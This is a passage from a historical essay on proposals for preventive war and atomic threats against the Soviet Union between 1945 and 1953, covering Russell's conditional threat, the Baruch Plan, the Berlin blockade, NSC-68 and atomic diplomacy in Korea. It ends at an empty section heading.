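Blitz holds that Russell never publicly advocated preventive war, only a conditional threat meant to prevent war. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect that he will face the death penalty unless he confesses. The officer wants a confession, unlike a prosecutor who seeks the death penalty after the verdict and wants an execution.

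Perkins accepts much of this but thinks Blitz makes the threat sound too mild. His reply, *Russell and Preventive War*, points out that Russell's policy called for war rather than another warning if Moscow refused. Russell confirmed this in 1959, when John Freeman asked him on the BBC whether he would have been prepared to use the bombs if the Soviets had not given way. "I should," Russell said, adding that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called."

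In *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War*, Blitz answers that governments should reconsider a threat before carrying it out, because circumstances may have changed. He also compares Russell's policy to the American demand in 2001 that the Taliban hand over the leaders of al-Qaeda, which he treats as self-defense. The comparison is weak, because al-Qaeda had already attacked the United States, whereas the Soviet Union had only rejected a treaty. Russell meant his threat, so he was proposing a conditional preventive war.

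Alan Ryan, one of Russell's biographers, writes that the content of Russell's advocacy "always included the probability of war," and that only the tone varied, depending on whether Russell expected a long war or a short one. Perkins replies that this is false for 1945–47, when Russell usually said that Moscow would back down. Ryan's description fits the spring of 1948 much better.

Perkins thinks Russell's optimism matters morally because only people who expect a threat to fail believe they are choosing war. He argues that the optimist deserves less blame, even if the threat turns out to be a terrible mistake. By the same reasoning, he concedes that the letter to Marseille was morally equivalent to advocating war outright.

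Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, rejects the distinction. He imagines a killer who has resolved to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka-dot dress. Lackey argues that the killer is no less wicked if he thinks such dresses are rare, because he should be judged by what he has resolved to do. Russell, likewise, had resolved that the West should drop atomic bombs on Soviet cities if Moscow refused.

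The analogy leaves out the purpose of a threat. Russell wanted the threat to bring about the agreement that would make war unnecessary, whereas the killer is not trying to stop anyone from wearing polka dots. The threat's chance of success is therefore part of the case for it. Lackey argues more convincingly that people who make threats have a duty to find out how likely those threats are to work. Russell knew very little about how Stalin would respond. Between December 1947 and May 1948 he went from thinking Moscow would probably yield to thinking it would not, yet he still endorsed the threat in private.

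A government that issues an ultimatum must also decide what to do if Moscow refuses. In the earlier example, with a one-in-ten chance of a later war, waiting had an expected harm of 10 and striking had one of 15, so the government should wait. Suppose it instead threatens to strike, means it, and puts the chance of refusal at one in five. If Soviet agreement would remove the danger completely, the expected harm of the threat is 0.2 × 15, or 3, which is much lower than that of waiting. But if Moscow refuses, the government again has to choose between waiting, at 10, and striking, at 15, and it should back down. Moscow can work this out too, so it has little reason to believe the threat.

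The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Blitz cites, argued that it can be right to threaten something that it would be wrong to do. Russell's example supports this argument only if the other side believes the threat. Lackey suspects that Stalin would have believed an American ultimatum only if Truman had publicly and irrevocably committed himself to carrying it out. In that case, Russell's policy would have produced either a failed bluff or a commitment to mass killing. Lackey also suspects that an ultimatum alone might have led the Soviet army to occupy Western Europe, a risk that the calculation leaves out.

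### Russell's denials

Eight days after the Westminster talk, Russell wrote to the *Observer*, accurately, that he had not urged immediate war with Russia but had said the democracies should be prepared to use force and make this clear to Moscow. In his 1950 Nobel Prize lecture, he joked that anyone who advocated preventive war should spend two hours a day in a pool with mechanical sharks. In 1951 he admitted in the *New Statesman* that he had once hoped threats might induce the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan.

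In October 1953 Russell told *The Nation* that the story that he had supported "a preventive atom war" was "a Communist invention." A year later Marseille published the 1948 letter. In 1959 Russell told Freeman it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war, and said he did not repent of it. When a reader pointed out the contradiction, Russell wrote that he had completely forgotten ever favoring threats of war. His letter, which a reader quoted in The Spectator's *Philosophic doubt* (1970), concluded, "I have no excuse to offer." In 1962 he again denied having advocated war against the Soviet Union, calling the claim a "fiction."

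Ronald Clark, another biographer, thinks Russell was trying to hide his bellicose period. Perkins finds most of the early denials true, if "preventive war" means attacking without an ultimatum. He doesn't believe Russell forgot the policy altogether, since the 1953 denial referred readers to the 1951 letter that admitted it. He guesses that Russell did forget the letter to Marseille, and was then vague about its contents because they would have embarrassed a leader of the peace movement. Blitz thinks critics wore Russell down until he confused the two positions himself.

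Perkins's explanation accounts for more of the evidence. In his autobiography, Russell defended his 1948 view by saying he had thought Russia very likely to yield, the opposite of what he had told Marseille. But he was in his nineties by then, and a bad memory could have caused the same mistake.

### Churchill

Winston Churchill was out of office from July 1945 to October 1951, and the Office of Net Assessment study counts him as an advocate of preventive war during those years. His public speeches support a milder description. He told the House of Commons on 23 January 1948 that the best chance of preventing war was to "bring matters to a head" with the Soviet government and reach a settlement before it was too late. At Llandudno in Wales that October, he said that the West was more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if it made its demands before the Russians had the bomb,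 but he did not say what should happen if they refused.

Others recorded Churchill going further in private. His doctor, Lord Moran, quoted him as saying in August 1946, "We ought not to wait until Russia is ready." Moran reworked his diaries before publishing them twenty years later, so the wording is uncertain. According to a secondhand account in an FBI memorandum, Churchill urged Styles Bridges, a Republican senator, in 1947 to press for an atomic attack on the Kremlin.

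The best evidence that Churchill proposed an ultimatum is an April 1948 cable from Lewis Douglas, the American ambassador in London. Douglas reported Churchill's view that the West should tell the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or "we will raze their cities." He wrote soon after the event, to officials who needed to know what Churchill thought. The ultimatum resembled Russell's, but its demand concerned territory rather than atomic energy.

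### Burnham and von Neumann

In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), James Burnham, an American political theorist and former Trotskyist, dated the start of the Third World War to April 1944, when Greek sailors under Communist influence mutinied at Alexandria. He thought that atomic weapons would be safe only under a single power's control, and that the alternative to a Communist world empire was an American one "capable of exercising decisive world control."

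Burnham proposed a political and economic offensive backed by force, rather than a plan to bomb Moscow by a certain date. But if, as he argued, a world war had been under way since 1944, an American attack would not start one. General Anderson's redefinition of an act of war, published the same year, had much the same effect.

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped design the plutonium bomb, said bluntly, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He supposedly then asked why a bombing set for five o'clock should not happen at one. Blitz cites this as an example of real advocacy of preventive war, because nothing Moscow could do would call off the attack.

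The quotation is poorly attested because all three later versions depend on one article by the journalist Clay Blair, published in *Life* in February 1957, just after von Neumann's death. Steve Heims cited the article in a book, William Poundstone's *Prisoner's Dilemma* relied on Heims, and Blitz took the quotation from Poundstone. The remark may well be genuine, but it does not establish exactly what von Neumann proposed, or when.

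### Congress and the public

A few members of Congress made similar statements. In late 1945 Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, a Democrat who worked on atomic legislation, said that with "vision and guts and plenty of atomic bombs" the United States could compel mankind to keep the peace. His threat applied to every country and included no deadline or particular demand on Moscow.

Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, the main sponsor of the Atomic Energy Act, seems to have gone further in private after the Soviet test. Lilienthal wrote in his diary in the autumn of 1949 that McMahon's talk of inevitable war amounted to "blow them off the face of the earth, quick," before they did the same to America. The quoted words are Lilienthal's account of what he thought McMahon meant, and he may have overstated it because the two disagreed about how many weapons the country needed.

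Time's *Background For War* reported in 1950 that preventive war stayed "on the tongues of the American people" even after Truman had quieted his officials. According to the magazine, very few Americans still believed that anyone could conciliate the Kremlin, and very few were content to wait for an attack. This was a journalist's impression, but when pollsters in the early 1950s asked directly about starting a war with the Soviet Union, most Americans opposed it.

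## What the monopoly achieved as a threat

Between 1945 and 1949, when it had the only atomic bombs, the United States offered to give them up in return for an agreement on atomic energy, but it never got one. It also tried to get its way by leaving its rivals to worry about the bombs. The Soviet retreats credited to the bomb mostly had other causes, though it probably did make Stalin more careful about letting a crisis turn into a war.

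### The offer to share control

In January 1946, Byrnes appointed Groves to a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Their plan, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, came out in March.

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected their first idea, a ban on atomic weapons checked by inspectors. Many of the steps in making fuel for peaceful uses are also steps in making explosive for bombs, so inspectors would have to watch all of them. A single gaseous diffusion plant would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to know as much as the people they were checking, and few good scientists would want to spend their careers looking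 for evidence of bad faith. Countries that ran such plants themselves would also suspect each other of cheating, which would give each a reason to cheat first.

The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority do all the dangerous work. It would control uranium from the mine onward and run the plants that made explosive material, while countries and companies could do safer work, such as running small research reactors. Inspectors would no longer have to work out what a national plant was for, because building one would itself break the rules.

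The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would still have plants of their own. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study written for Congress, reports that the consultants thought the offender would need about a year to make enough bombs to matter. In one participant's scenario, the other countries would go to war during that year with conventional weapons, attacking the stolen plant first. So even the plan for peaceful control relied on attacking a country before it had a bomb, though with a broken treaty as the justification.

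The report was vaguer about how to get there. The American monopoly would end in stages, but the consultants set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Wu finds that they wrote about stages reluctantly, because Acheson's committee insisted. Vannevar Bush, a committee member, pointed out that the United States had demobilized while the Soviet Union had kept large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave Moscow stronger. The consultants feared that spelling this out would make the plan look distrustful. Even so, the published text, which Soviet officials could also read, assured Americans that if the plan broke down partway, they would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons."

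### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He kept the Authority, but in his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he also called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of countries that broke the rules, for example by possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender.

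Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto penalties was a reversal for the United States, which had wanted the veto in the United Nations Charter so that nobody could order American forces into a war without its consent. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups both opposed the penalties as unworkable. Baruch argued that a country might build a bomb within a year of seizing a plant, which left little time for debate. But punishing a great power meant fighting it, and countries willing to do that could have fought without a Security Council vote. The demand probably did more to reduce Soviet goodwill than to improve security.

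Baruch also settled when the United States would give up its bombs, which the consultants had left open. It would stop making them and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Only the United States had any. Meanwhile, a committee would study how to ensure compliance.

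| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority runs them | The Authority runs them | Countries keep their own |
| Punishment | Left to the politicians | Penalties that no country can veto | Up to the Security Council, with the veto |
| American bombs | Given up at some unspecified stage | Given up once controls work | Destroyed before controls exist |

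Moscow later gave some ground on inspection. In July Gromyko was still telling a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that they appeared to oppose verification altogether. Documents from Stalin's files, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that on 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested proposing permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and that Stalin agreed two days later. But these bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, so Moscow could presumably have used its veto to limit what they did.

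At the end of December 1946 the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went to the Security Council, which could not adopt it without Soviet consent and sent the problem back to the commission. Moscow therefore did not have to veto the plan, though writers often say it did. The talks continued without result until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

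### Why neither side would go first

Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the United States was sure that others could not arm against it. Under Gromyko's proposed ban, the Americans would have given up their main counterweight to the Soviet army in exchange for a promise. Soviet negotiators acknowledged that once the first treaty had abolished the bombs, nothing guaranteed a second treaty on controls. A later Soviet amendment called for destroying the weapons but made no provision for the explosive material inside them, which a government could have used to build new ones.

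The order of steps in Baruch's plan was no better for Moscow. The Authority's first job would be to survey the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. The Americans would destroy those bombs only when most countries agreed that the safeguards gave everyone security, and most countries on the commission voted with Washington. Soviet delegates asked what assurance they had that the bombs would be destroyed but, according to Wu, never got a more precise answer.

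A survey would also have helped American bombers, because international inspectors would have had to visit Soviet atomic installations. In 1949 the Harmon committee still knew too little about these installations to assign bombs to them. Whether or not Stalin thought of this, it made his side of the bargain hard to reverse. If the plan collapsed, he could have expelled the inspectors, but they would already have known where the plants were, and the United States would still have known how to rebuild the bombs it had dismantled.

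A fairer sequence might not have saved the plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb." The recollection is late, but it fits Stalin's actions at the time, since his crash program was already ten months old when Baruch spoke. Baruch's terms made it easier for Moscow to refuse without looking unreasonable. Stalin also risked little by refusing, because the United States attached no threat to its offer.

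### The Soviet withdrawal from Iran

Some Americans came to believe that Truman had driven the Soviet army out of Iran by threatening to use the bomb. Soviet and British troops had occupied the country during the war and were due to leave by 2 March 1946. On that day the Soviet government announced only a partial withdrawal. According to RFE/RL, the Iranian prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, returned from Moscow three days later and reported that Stalin would not back down on autonomy for Azerbaijan. Soviet troops were protecting a separatist government in that northern region. Iran took its complaint to the United Nations with American support, and the last Soviet troops left in May.

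Senator Henry Jackson told the most dramatic version of the story, which he said he had heard from Truman. In his account, as reported in TIME's *Nation Good Old Days*, Truman summoned Gromyko to the White House and told him the United States would drop the bomb unless the Soviet army left Iran within 48 hours. "They moved in 24 hours," Jackson said. Soviet troops did not finish withdrawing until about two months after the deadline.

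Truman did not claim to have sent Stalin an ultimatum until 1952, according to *Truman's Ultimatum to Stalin on the 1946 Azerbaijan Crisis* (Thorpe, 1978), which calls the ultimatum a myth that Truman created and scholars kept alive. The White House corrected Truman the same day he made the claim. A blog post, *Did Truman threaten a nuclear strike if the Soviet Union didn't withdraw* (2018), quotes a spokesman saying the president had used the word in a "non-technical layman sense" and was referring to American leadership at the United Nations and to diplomatic pressure.

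The threat Moscow faced was therefore public embarrassment and a quarrel with Washington. Stalin knew that the United States had the bomb and was backing Iran, but there is no good evidence that anyone told him it would use the bomb on Iran's behalf. He gave up the occupation, and Iran agreed to an oil deal in return.

The aftermath is better evidence of Soviet caution. Avey notes in *Tempting Fate*, a study of why countries without nuclear weapons confront countries that have them, that Iran later went back on the oil agreement and Stalin did not send his troops back in. He had also retreated elsewhere. In August 1945 he asked for an occupation zone in Japan, Truman refused, and by the end of the month the Soviet military had forbidden its ships and planes to go near Hokkaido, the northernmost main island. A year later he demanded a say in controlling the Turkish Straits, then dropped the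 matter when Turkey refused with American and British support. But the Soviet Union had no ocean-going navy to match the American one, so he would have had reason to be careful in both places even if the United States had not had the bomb.

### Berlin and the B-29s

The Berlin blockade is a better test of the bomb's influence, because Stalin challenged the United States directly and Truman answered by sending bombers. On 1 June 1948 the Western powers agreed to set up a West German state, and on 18 June they announced a new currency for their zones. Stalin told their ambassadors on 3 August that once a German government existed there would be nothing left to discuss. According to Avey, Stalin hoped that cutting off Berlin would force the Western powers either to negotiate over Germany as a whole or to leave the city. The American monopoly did not deter him from imposing the blockade.

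In July Truman sent the B-29s to Britain, with no deadline and no explicit threat. Holloway calls this the most overt use of the bomb to support American foreign policy in these years, and says it signaled a willingness to defend Western Europe with atomic weapons. Officials gave plainer hints later, during the Korean War. But the B-29s sent to Britain could not carry atomic bombs. An article on the website American Foreign Relations says they "may have been modified" to do so, but Avey supports Holloway and finds that until the middle of 1948 all the bombers that could carry the weapon belonged to one group based in New Mexico.

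It is unclear whether Moscow knew this. The historian Vojtech Mastny, whom Avey cites, concludes that Soviet intelligence had accurate enough information about American strength, including the number of atomic bombs. If it also knew about the planes, Stalin could have dismissed the deployment as a bluff, though bombers that could carry atomic bombs might have followed.

Soviet leaders were worried before the B-29s arrived. On 9 June the Soviet embassy protested about published remarks by General George Kenney, then head of Strategic Air Command, that described a plan to destroy Moscow, Leningrad and other cities with atomic bombs. On 30 June, within a week of the full blockade, the Politburo approved new antiaircraft forces, mainly to protect Moscow.

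The blockade lasted another ten months after the bombers landed. Stalin lifted it in exchange for a meeting of foreign ministers about Germany, where the Soviet side confirmed Western access to Berlin and failed to stop the new West German state. The airlift, not the bombers, caused this clear Soviet defeat by keeping the city supplied.

The case that the bomb mattered rests on steps Stalin did not take during the Berlin blockade. Soviet forces could have crippled the airlift by jamming Western radar, but they did not, and Soviet officers kept working with Western officers at the center that managed the air routes. The Soviets announced gunnery practice in the air corridors but rarely carried it out near Western planes. They also let a lot of food and coal into the western sectors from the Soviet zone. The historian Victor Gobarev found in Russian archives that Soviet troops in Germany were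 not ready to attack at short notice because nobody had told them to prepare.

Avey argues that Stalin kept the Berlin crisis small partly to give Washington no reason to use the bomb, but admits that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American atomic response when making their decisions. Some of their restraint has simpler explanations. Trade continued partly because the Soviet zone needed it and could not easily stop it. At first, officials on both sides doubted that planes could supply a city, so Stalin had no reason to risk shooting any down.

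By the spring of 1949 that explanation no longer applied. The airlift had succeeded, and Stalin accepted defeat when he could still have escalated. His army was much stronger than the Western forces in Germany, so he might have expected to win the first weeks of a conventional war. Fear of atomic bombing plausibly explains his choice, though he could also have feared a long war against American industry. The B-29s in Britain contributed little to his restraint, since Soviet forces had been just as careful before the bombers arrived.

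### Stalin's response to the monopoly

After Hiroshima, Stalin told his scientists, "Build the bomb—it will remove the great danger from us." A decree of 20 August 1945 put the project under a special committee chaired by Lavrentii Beria, his longtime security chief. Stalin was determined not to look intimidated until the project produced a weapon. He belittled the bomb in public, though he privately called it a "powerful thing."

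American officials had hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. When the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945 to discuss the peace settlement, Molotov was more stubborn than they expected. At a reception, Byrnes told him that if he didn't stop stalling, "I am going to pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket." According to *American Foreign Relations*, Molotov answered with jokes meant to show that Byrnes could gain nothing by mentioning the bomb. Stalin called this policy of standing firm "tenacity and steadfastness." Holloway explains that Stalin feared any sign of weakness would invite more pressure.

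Stalin said in 1949 that America was less ready to attack than the Soviet Union was to repel an attack. But he thought the United States would use atomic bombs if war began for some other reason, and he spent heavily on fighters, radar and antiaircraft guns to defend against them. After the Soviet test he said that if the bomb had come a year or a year and a half later, "we perhaps would have gotten it 'tested' against ourselves."

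The existence of the American monopoly hastened the Soviet bomb more than any threat based on it. Stalin had learned of the Allied project from spies during the war but kept his own effort small while he was fighting Germany. Hiroshima showed that the weapon worked and that he lacked it. His decree expanding the Soviet project came before Byrnes's joke and almost three years before the B-29s reached Britain, and by January 1946 he had told Kurchatov to spare no expense. Later American pressure could not have sped the project up much, so gentler diplomacy would probably not have slowed it.

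Holloway concludes that the bomb made Soviet leaders both more cautious and less willing to compromise. These effects are compatible because Stalin wanted to avoid both war with the United States and any concession that looked like the result of a threat. In Berlin, he began a confrontation over an issue that mattered to him but was careful to keep it from becoming a war.

Political scientists disagree about how much nuclear weapons help in such disputes. Matthew Kroenig, as Avey summarizes the debate, finds that states with larger arsenals than their opponents tend to win crises. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann find that nuclear weapons help deter attacks but are poor at forcing an opponent to change course. The monopoly years fit Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding better. The United States never made Moscow accept international control or stop work on its own bomb, and the strongest evidence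 of atomic influence is that Stalin did not escalate over Berlin.

The monopoly's most useful effect for the United States may have been on American confidence. Holloway thinks that the bomb made Americans more willing to promise to defend other countries, above all in the North Atlantic Treaty. They could make that promise without any concession from Stalin. But Stalin saw a Western bloc that included part of Germany as a threat, and more of one because of the American monopoly, so he blockaded Berlin to try to stop it from forming.

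None of this directly shows whether an ultimatum of the kind Russell proposed would have worked, because Truman never sent one. Stalin did give up lesser aims, in Japan and Turkey for example, when pursuing them risked a clash. But an ultimatum on atomic energy would have required him to abandon, under an open threat, the one project he thought would protect him from such threats, and he would probably have refused.

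## The debate after the Soviet test, 1949–1954

After the Soviet test, some American officers and officials found the case for attacking stronger than before, even though an ultimatum could no longer stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The United States was at last acquiring enough bombs and bombers to devastate the Soviet Union, while the Soviet atomic force was still tiny. They expected this superiority to lose its value within a few years, even if the United States kept building bombs faster, because once Moscow had enough bombs to wreck American industry, a larger American stockpile would not undo the damage. Time, setting out their argument in 1950, cited its August 1945 remark that 500 bombs would be as decisive as 50,000.

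### The danger year in NSC-68

In 1948 the National Security Council had put the danger date at 1955 at the latest. NSC-68, written in early 1950, moved it up to 1954. Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan as head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, led the drafting. According to *NSC-68*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze thought Soviet leaders had become confident enough to take bigger risks, perhaps including force in some local dispute, and that this could start a general war by accident. He did not think that Moscow was plotting a surprise attack.

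Nitze's team took its dates from intelligence estimates of the Soviet stockpile, which appear in the National Security Council's *Excerpts from NSC-68*. The CIA expected the Soviets to have 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950, 45 to 90 by mid-1952 and 200 by mid-1954. For planning, the team assumed that 40 to 60 percent of the bombs sent would reach their targets, according to the text reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. At that rate, 80 to 120 bombs from a stockpile of 200 would reach their targets.

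The date was uncertain. The CIA's separate estimate of April 1950 gave the Soviet Union until the end of 1955 to build its 200th bomb, and the conclusions of NSC-68 placed the danger "within the next four or five years." People who repeated the numbers sometimes made them more alarming. For example, LeMay's figure of 45 to 90 bombs delivered on the United States by mid-1952 was the CIA's range for how many bombs the Soviet Union would have.

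NSC-68 also said that the Soviet Union was better suited to a surprise attack than the United States, because a police state had an enormous advantage in keeping its preparations secret and deciding quickly. An American president who let the danger year arrive would therefore face an enemy that could cripple the country and hide its intention to do so.

### Four courses of action

The ninth chapter of *NSC 68*, which Nitze's team drafted for the National Security Council, compares four policies: continuing current programs, isolation, war, and a rapid buildup of the political, economic and military strength of the United States and its allies.

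NSC 68 rejected continuing current programs because American strength was declining relative to Soviet strength. Without larger conventional forces, it argued, the United States would have to answer each small Soviet advance with either total war or ineffectual protests. It also rejected isolation, which would let Moscow dominate most of Europe and Asia. It warned that Americans who had withdrawn to the Western Hemisphere might eventually favor a surprise attack on the Soviet Union out of desperation.

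Nitze's team took the advocates of war seriously. Some argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and was holding back its armies only because that suited it for the moment. Others doubted that democracies could mobilize their resources without the shock of war. The team called this second argument "a powerful argument in the light of history," presumably thinking of the years before Pearl Harbor.

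NSC 68 raised much the same military objection to war as the Harmon committee had. It added that the long struggle after the bombing would destroy Western Europe's free institutions and much of its ability to recover.

The other objections applied even if the United States won. A surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive." Many people would doubt that the war was just, especially in Western Europe, where Soviet occupiers would have killed their most articulate opponents during the war. These doubts would make it hard for the United States to build a stable international order afterward. Victory would also bring the United States little closer to winning the contest between the two political systems.

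NSC 68 ruled out an attack unless the Soviet Union was about to strike. It raised both military and moral objections, and the military one was already weakening. A few more years of bomb production might remove it but would not make a surprise attack any less repugnant.

NSC 68 called for the United States and its allies to build up their defenses quickly, so that 200 Soviet bombs would no longer be enough for a crippling blow. The danger date would then be "pushed into the future," and the Soviet system might change in the meantime. By making a later war less likely, a buildup would weaken the case for fighting immediately. But an enemy that saw a buildup coming would have its own reason to strike before it was finished. Nitze's team admitted that the longer the United States put off starting, the greater the risk of war during the buildup.

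NSC 68 went beyond defense and called for covert operations to support unrest and revolt in selected countries under Soviet control. It also opposed promising not to use atomic weapons first, because America's allies, who had few conventional forces, would think the United States was abandoning them. In January, however, Nitze had advised Secretary of State Dean Acheson to start with a presumption in favor of using atomic weapons only in retaliation.

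Nitze thought the program in NSC 68 would cost about $50 billion a year, but left the figure out of the paper because he expected to lose other officials' support if he included it. The United States was then spending about 6 percent of its $255 billion national product, or roughly $15 billion, on its military. Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, had promised Truman he would hold costs down, and on 22 March he stormed out of a meeting called to discuss the draft. Truman received the finished paper on 7 April but did not endorse it until after the Korean War began, and then tripled the defense budget.

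### Matthews and Anderson

By late August 1950 North Korean troops had pushed the American and South Korean armies into a corner of the peninsula around the port of Pusan. On 25 August Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace." He said this would make Americans "the first aggressors for peace."

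The State Department disavowed the speech the next day. It said that Matthews had not cleared his remarks with the department, that they did not represent American policy, and that the United States did not favor starting a war of any kind. Truman reprimanded Matthews but kept him in office until the following summer, when he made him ambassador to Ireland.

Within a week a newspaper in Montgomery, Alabama, printed an interview with General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, which trained senior officers. His 1947 volume of the Strategic Bombing Survey had called the building of a hostile force an act of war. Time quoted his boast that, given the order, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week." Anderson added that he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilization. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, suspended him on 1 September,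 and Anderson retired at the end of the year.

Truman answered both men that evening in a broadcast about Korea. "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war," he said, calling such war a weapon of dictators.

Anderson's boast was also doubtful on military grounds. Time pointed out that by "nests" he must have meant bomb factories. Bombing them would not have destroyed the weapons already made and hidden, which the magazine put at more than 10 and fewer than 60. Even the factories were hard to identify, as American analysts had found in 1949. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could take Western Europe, which Time thought was worth more to Moscow than every target the United States could destroy in Russia.

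Truman's response ended most public advocacy of preventive war by people under his authority. It had less effect on what officials said in private, and some of them were soon able to apply the argument to an actual war.

### Atomic threats in Korea

On the first night of the Korean crisis, 25 June 1950, Truman asked Vandenberg whether American planes could destroy Soviet air bases near Korea. Vandenberg said they could if they used atomic bombs, and Truman ordered plans for such an attack in case the Soviet Union joined the fighting. Nobody in the room objected, according to Dingman's *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (1988). This was planning for a wider war, and both Truman and Eisenhower held back from using the bomb over the next three years.

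American officials tried to get some political benefit from the country's atomic weapons, and Truman moved bombers three times. In 1948 officials had doubted that sending B-29s to Britain did much to settle the Berlin crisis. Dingman finds that by 1950 they remembered the deployment more favorably, as a model for showing strength without provoking an enemy.

| Date | Deployment | Likely purpose | What followed |
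|---|---|---|---|
| July 1950 | B-29s to Britain, with bombs complete except for their nuclear cores | Show resolve to Moscow and to a doubtful British government | North Korea continued to advance |
| Late July 1950 | Ten atomic-capable B-29s ordered to Guam, again without cores | Deter China from attacking Taiwan or entering the war | China moved troops toward Korea in August and intervened in the autumn |
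| April 1951 | B-29s to Guam, with nine complete bombs | Deter air attacks from outside Korea and help Truman dismiss General Douglas MacArthur | No such air attacks, but China's largest ground offensive so far |

In the summer of 1950 Truman avoided an explicit threat. When Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA director, proposed asking the United Nations to approve use of the bomb, Truman declined, though he told his Cabinet that the Soviets were "seventy percent bluffers." Someone, probably Acheson, told the *New York Times* about the flight across the Pacific, but it is uncertain whether Chinese or Soviet leaders understood that the planes could carry atomic weapons. China did not invade Taiwan, but it began preparing to fight in Korea within days of the newspaper's report.

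Truman was clumsier that November, after Chinese troops attacked in force. He told reporters that the use of the bomb had always been under consideration and that the field commander would be in charge of it. The White House hurried to correct him, and Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington in alarm. The administration did not move bombers this time. Military planners had concluded that atomic weapons would be useful in Korea mainly to cover a retreat, and Acheson did not trust Chinese leaders to respond rationally to a hint that the United States might use them.

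On 25 January 1951 the National Security Council discussed how useful the atomic bomb was. Stuart Symington, who ran the agency for mobilizing national resources, called it America's "political ace." Acheson replied that it was a "political liability," because threatening to use it would terrify the allies without worrying the Soviets. Walter Bedell Smith, the director of central intelligence, spoke at Truman's request. By Dingman's account, Smith described atomic superiority as a wasting asset, best used before the Soviet stockpile grew so large that Moscow would risk atomic war.

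Dingman reports that nobody objected, and infers that the administration meant to keep atomic weapons among its tools. The inference is fair, but silence in a meeting is poor evidence that the others wanted to attack. "Using" the advantage could mean bombing the Soviet Union, or only taking a harder line while American threats were still effective.

The deployment of atomic bombs in April 1951 was the most serious. Truman told Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that enemy planes were parked wingtip to wingtip in Manchuria and that Moscow might be about to strike by air and sea. He promised to consult a committee of the National Security Council before using the bombs. The intelligence reports reaching Washington were less alarming than his description, and he had another reason to act. He had decided to dismiss MacArthur, who was publicly challenging his conduct of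 the war, and needed the Joint Chiefs' support. Sending the bombs showed them that he accepted much of MacArthur's strategy despite dismissing him.

Washington gave MacArthur's successor, General Matthew Ridgway, conditional authority to retaliate with atomic weapons if the enemy launched a major air attack from outside Korea. It also sent Charles Burton Marshall, one of Nitze's staff, to Hong Kong to get a warning to Beijing. He told his contacts that the United States could set China's development back by decades. The bombers went home in late June, just before a speech by the Soviet delegate at the United Nations opened the way to armistice talks. The speech surprised Truman, and Dingman thinks the failure of two Chinese ground offensives is more likely to have prompted it than the bombers.

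The best-known atomic threat of the Korean War dates from Eisenhower's first months in office, but it may never have been made. In 1956 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, claimed in *Life* that he had ended the war by sending China an "unmistakable warning" through India. Dingman examined the records of Dulles's talks with Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, in May 1953. Dulles said on 21 May that if the armistice talks failed, the United States would probably make a stronger military effort, which might extend the area of conflict. When Nehru raised the danger again the next day, Dulles let the subject drop.

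Eisenhower's council had discussed using atomic weapons in Korea and China since February, without much urgency. On 13 May Vice President Richard Nixon suggested that drastic action might be better now than later, when the Soviet Union would have more bombs. Eisenhower dismissed the suggestion, which repeated Smith's argument. A week later he accepted that any expanded war would include atomic strikes on China, under a plan that needed a year of preparation. According to a document published by the State Department, the Joint Chiefs warned that expanding the war could lead to a long and costly war with China, a war with the Soviet Union in Asia, or global war.

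Some historians still link the council's discussions to Dulles's visit and see an attempt at atomic coercion. Others think no threat was necessary, because Beijing already knew about the American atomic arsenal and that Eisenhower might use it. That possibility is hard to rule out, but the timing suggests that the threat had little effect. Stalin died in March, and on 30 March, nearly two months before Dulles saw Nehru, China gave ground on the return of prisoners, the main obstacle to an armistice.

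### Solarium and the two-year deadline

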